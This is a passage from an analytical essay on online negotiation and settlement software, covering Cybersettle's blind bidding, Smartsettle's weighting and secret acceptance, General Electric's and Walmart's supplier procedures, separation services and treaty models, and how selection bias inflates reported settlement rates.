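Cybersettle's own figures give a rough idea of how often parties accept. In December 2004, lawyers were taking part in almost half of the offers that the other side made through the system, up from earlier years, when many had been wary of settling claims online (Claims Journal, 2004). In 2011, the company's chief executive said that 65 per cent of parties who used the three-round process settled (Blackman, 2011). If both figures applied to the same claims, about a third of all attempts would end in a settlement.

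The company also said in 2004 that about 60 per cent of all cases entered into the system settled within 60 days. That is hard to reconcile with the participation figure unless the company counted only cases in which both sides had bid, or many cases took several attempts. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes one large claim that did take several attempts, failing on its first submission and settling the next day on its third.

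Even so, participation of almost half is high for this field. On Inspire, only about a fifth of the people who could have improved their deal went back to try. The lawyers had more reason to try, because they still had an unresolved claim and perhaps a long wait for court, while Inspire users already had an agreement good enough to sign. Trying the program also took only a few minutes and revealed nothing if it failed.

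Lawyers who used online settlement were still a minority of their profession. In 2007, ABA Journal's *Settling It Online* reported that lawyers used it in only a small fraction of all cases. The article noted that soft-tissue injuries, which are hard to see on a scan, need explaining, and a program that accepts only a number can't take an explanation into account.

### When the buyer writes the clause

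*Computers step in for lawyers at GE* (Sanchez, 2011) describes General Electric's procedure in Italy. The claimant paid a $500 filing fee, and each side uploaded documents that the other could read and entered three secret figures. If the figures did not meet, a facilitator read the documents and tried to work out a compromise. If that failed, an arbitrator decided the case online, without a hearing. General Electric's account in Wolters Kluwer's *Anti-Arbitration* puts the total cost at $1,500 and the longest wait at three months.

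Blackman reports that 15 disputes worth €136,000 settled during a three-month trial, an average of about €9,000 each. The figures don't include how many disputes entered the procedure, so we can't calculate a settlement rate to compare with Cybersettle's 65 per cent. Some employees and suppliers doubted that their claims would get a fair hearing. The process also gave people no way to vent, which matters less to a company chasing an unpaid invoice than to someone who has been hurt.

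A supplier could refuse to bid a realistic figure, but an arbitrator would then impose a decision. It could have refused the clause when it signed the contract, but it would have risked losing a large customer. The use of Cybersettle in Italy is therefore at least as strong evidence of General Electric's bargaining power as it is of what suppliers wanted.

The clause is also less even-handed than it looks, because General Electric received many small claims and could learn from each one how to bid, while a small supplier might use the system once.

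Walmart has gone further by letting a chatbot from Pactum negotiate with some of its suppliers. Cybersettle is meant to be neutral, but this chatbot negotiates on Walmart's behalf, and Walmart decides what it may offer and what it should ask for in return. A supplier may accept because the trade is good, such as a longer contract in exchange for a discount, or because it doesn't want to annoy its biggest customer, and the acceptance rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

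Suppliers may accept a machine's terms because the terms are attractive or because the buyer has power over them. To tell which, a researcher could compare suppliers who depend heavily on the buyer with suppliers who have plenty of other customers. If both groups accept equally often, the terms are probably attractive, but if the dependent suppliers accept more often, the buyer's power is the likelier explanation.

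### Smartsettle and secret acceptance

Smartsettle, developed by Ernest Thiessen's company in British Columbia, has two versions, each meant to address a problem with simple blind bidding. Smartsettle ONE changes the incentive to hold back, and Smartsettle Infinity handles many issues at once.

In *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE*, Thiessen and Holt (2017) illustrate the first version with an invented disability claim. The two sides make both visible bids, as in ordinary haggling, and secret ones. In the first session, the claimant secretly bids $55,000 and the insurer $40,000, so there is no deal. In the second, the claimant comes down to $48,000 and the insurer goes up to $54,000. The bids now overlap, so any figure between them would satisfy both sides.

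Splitting the overlap evenly would give $51,000. Smartsettle instead favours whoever made the smaller move in the last session, on the theory that this side had been more reasonable earlier. It weights each final bid by the size of that side's last move:

settlement = (7 × $48,000 + 14 × $54,000) ÷ (7 + 14) = $52,000

The claimant's last move was $7,000 and the insurer's was $14,000, so the settlement is closer to the insurer's bid, which is better for the claimant. If the claimant had bid $48,000 in the first session and stayed there, the claimant would have received the whole overlap under the same formula, for a settlement of $54,000.

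This is a clever answer to the problem Gabuthy and Marchand found, but it carries a risk. A claimant who immediately bids $48,000 against an insurer ready to pay exactly that will get $48,000 and never learn whether waiting would have brought more. Thiessen and Holt work for the company that sells the system and give no figures on how real claimants bid, so it isn't clear that the reward changes behaviour.

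Smartsettle Infinity is closer to the systems in the earlier experiments. The parties first draft an agreement with blanks for the disputed terms, and each party privately tells the program how much it cares about how each blank is filled. The program then suggests complete packages to all parties. Each party can secretly accept any of them, and the program reveals the acceptances only when every party has accepted the same package.

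Secret acceptance addresses some of the reasons people refuse. A buyer who accepts a package on Inspire shows the seller how far the buyer will go, even if the seller then refuses. With secret acceptance, the seller learns that the buyer accepted only if the seller accepts too. This should also reduce reactive devaluation, because neither side knows that the other likes the package until both have committed to it.

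Once the parties have a deal, the program looks for one that is better for everyone, as in Raiffa's post-settlement settlement. It chooses the package that makes the smallest of the parties' gains as large as possible, so the result depends on how their preference scales compare.

Holt, Ross and colleagues, in *BREXIT 2.0 Negotiation Simulation with Smartsettle Infinity*, demonstrated all this at a 2018 conference in Liverpool. The simulated parties were the United Kingdom, the European Parliament and the EU's member states, and the issues included the separation payment, tariffs, the customs union and the Irish border. The first agreement was worth 196 points to the member states, and the program then found one worth 212. Each point on their scale equaled £1 billion of separation payment, so the improvement was worth as much to them as another £16 billion.

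No government accepted anything, however. The team had inferred the preferences from public information on the internet, and robots played two of the three parties while the audience watched from the member states' side. Finding a package that satisfies assumed preferences tests only the program's calculations. A real government might have cared about sovereignty and found no slider for it.

One Accord, Thiessen's earlier system, had much the same design. Thiessen and McMahon explain in *Beyond Win-Win in Cyberspace* (2000) that the parties could agree beforehand to give one side more influence over how the program divided the gains. Thiessen and McMahon also expected the first deal to be inefficient and treated it as a reference point for the search. This gives each side a reason to bargain hard over the first deal, even though neither intends to keep it.

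Smartsettle has also settled at least one real dispute, as reported in Legal Futures' *Robot mediator settles first ever court case*. The article quotes Graham Ross, who also worked on the Brexit simulation. He thought the system would appeal to insurers in routine injury cases because they could bid high early, save on legal fees and reveal nothing if the bid failed. Cybersettle appealed to New York for the same reasons, which apply even when the parties are negotiating only one issue.

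### Separating couples

Couples who separate have several issues to settle and often value them differently. One may want to keep the house while the other cares more about savings or a pension, so software that finds trades should be useful to them. In Family_Winner, an Australian research system, both partners rated what they wanted, and the system used the ratings to allocate property, an approach related to Adjusted Winner. Australia's amica, a government-backed online service, suggests a division of property that the couple can accept or change.

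The service is meant for couples who are on good terms, so the people most likely to refuse an agreement would mostly not use it. A high rate of agreement would therefore be weak evidence of how other couples would respond.

Agreement is also a weaker sign of a good outcome here than between two companies. Suppose one partner has always managed the money and leaves a $100,000 investment account off the list. The program may suggest an equal split of the listed assets. If both partners accept, the one who didn't know about the account loses $50,000 without realizing it. A program could ask for bank and tax records before suggesting a division, and refer couples to a lawyer when one partner seems afraid or badly informed. But the data don't distinguish a partner who accepts out of fear from one who is content.

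### Treaties

Governments have used computer models in negotiations with far higher stakes, mostly to understand the consequences of a deal and seldom to choose one. *Supporting Negotiations* (Spector, 1993) describes RAINS, a model of acid rain from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe used it to test possible targets for sulphur and nitrogen emissions. A negotiator could propose a cut and see how much pollution would still fall on Europe's forests and lakes. Such a model doesn't include each government's preferences, so it can't show whether finance ministries would accept a target that protects the forests.

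Other analysts modelled what governments wanted, but they worked for one side. Before talks over American military bases in the Philippines in 1978, an analyst asked the American negotiators how much they cared about each issue and how much they thought the Filipinos did. The analyst then scored many packages for both sides and looked for efficient ones. American teams had similar help in talks on the Panama Canal in 1974 and on safety standards for oil tankers in 1978.

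These were exceptions. Spector writes that international negotiators usually had only their wits, their instructions and a little background from their staff. Many delegations arrived at complicated talks having barely analysed their own interests.

Better analysis doesn't always persuade people either. In the same collection, Gerhard Hafner, a practising negotiator, recalls a dispute at the United Nations conference on the Law of the Sea over how much of the seabed each coastal country should control. Developing countries wanted broad continental shelves. The American representative presented evidence that most of them would find no resources there and would gain more from narrow shelves and a large international area open to all. The developing countries rejected the argument, and the convention lets a country's shelf extend up to 350 nautical miles from its coast. Hafner writes that only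 a few countries, mostly industrialised ones, benefited.

Hafner offers this as an example of a poor outcome that analysis failed to prevent. But the developing countries had reason to distrust the analysis, because it came from a rival with its own interest in the open seabed. They may also have valued control over their own coasts for its own sake, or hoped that later surveys would find something, so they were not necessarily refusing better terms. The case shows that a calculation can achieve little when the other side supplies it and it covers only part of what people care about.

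A neutral source can do better, at least on questions of fact. At the same conference, delegates consulted a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to see how different fees would affect companies that mined the deep seabed. The model helped them reach a shared understanding of the problem, but it did not propose a treaty, and they still had to settle the fees themselves.

### What the cases have in common

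The table compares the main uses.

| Use | Typical stakes | Issues | What happens without a deal | Who brings the two sides in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City claims | about $11,000 | one | a lawsuit that may take years | the city |
| General Electric in Italy | about €9,000 | one | a facilitator, then an arbitrator | the buyer's contract |
| Manhattan small claims | up to $10,000 | one | a court hearing | the court |
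| Property after separation | a household's savings | several | lawyers or a court | the couple, with government backing |
| Treaty models | national interests | many | no treaty | governments, which keep the decision |

The Manhattan programme began in January 2021. *New York Court Launches ODR Pilot Program for Small Claims Cases* (Wilmet, 2021) reports that the court automatically referred eligible disputes over goods and services to a free platform with double-blind bidding, so neither side had to persuade the other to try it. People without lawyers could use the platform.

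Programs have had the most influence over terms where the parties dispute a single small sum, the alternative is slow or expensive, and an institution with many such disputes runs the process. Their influence shrinks as the stakes and the number of issues rise. *Case Studies*, Ross and Silver's review for Britain's Civil Justice Council, found that live online services, apart from blind bidding, only gave people a place to talk. The quality of the result still depended on the human mediator or arbitrator.

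This pattern fits the adoption view. A city, a large buyer or a court can get both sides to take part, and hardly anyone else has managed to. New York's departure shows that such backing can disappear when a new official does the calculations differently.

But the pattern could also arise because these institutions handle the easiest problems. A claim for money needs no weights, list of options or model of what people care about. We would expect blind bidding to do better than Smartsettle Infinity whether the cause is institutional backing or simplicity. Separation services such as amica are a better test because they have institutional backing but handle disputes over several issues. If they do well among couples who could easily have used a lawyer, backing matters more than simplicity.

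The pattern gives little support to the missed-trades view because the services people used most had no trades to offer, not because people refused the trades.

Newer services seem to work in a similar way. Software Finder, a directory of business software, lists Cybersettle as a platform for organisations with many claims that now uses AI to guide users towards a bidding strategy. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a former Cybersettle partner, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews its work. An arbitrator's award binds both sides, so people again consent to the procedure beforehand and cannot veto the terms.

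All of these records share a weakness because they include only the disputes that reached the service. Suppose a city offers online bidding for 1,000 claims. Lawyers take part in 500 of them, mostly the simple ones, and 325 settle. The service can truthfully report a settlement rate of 65 per cent, although it settled less than a third of all the claims and might have settled very few of the other 500 if their lawyers had taken part. If 98 per cent of the 325 would have settled anyway, the service produced only six or seven additional agreements.

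A city could measure what the service adds by offering it for a random half of its new claims and having adjusters handle the rest by telephone. It would then compare all the claims in both groups, including those whose lawyers never replied, on how long they took, what they cost and how much the injured person received.
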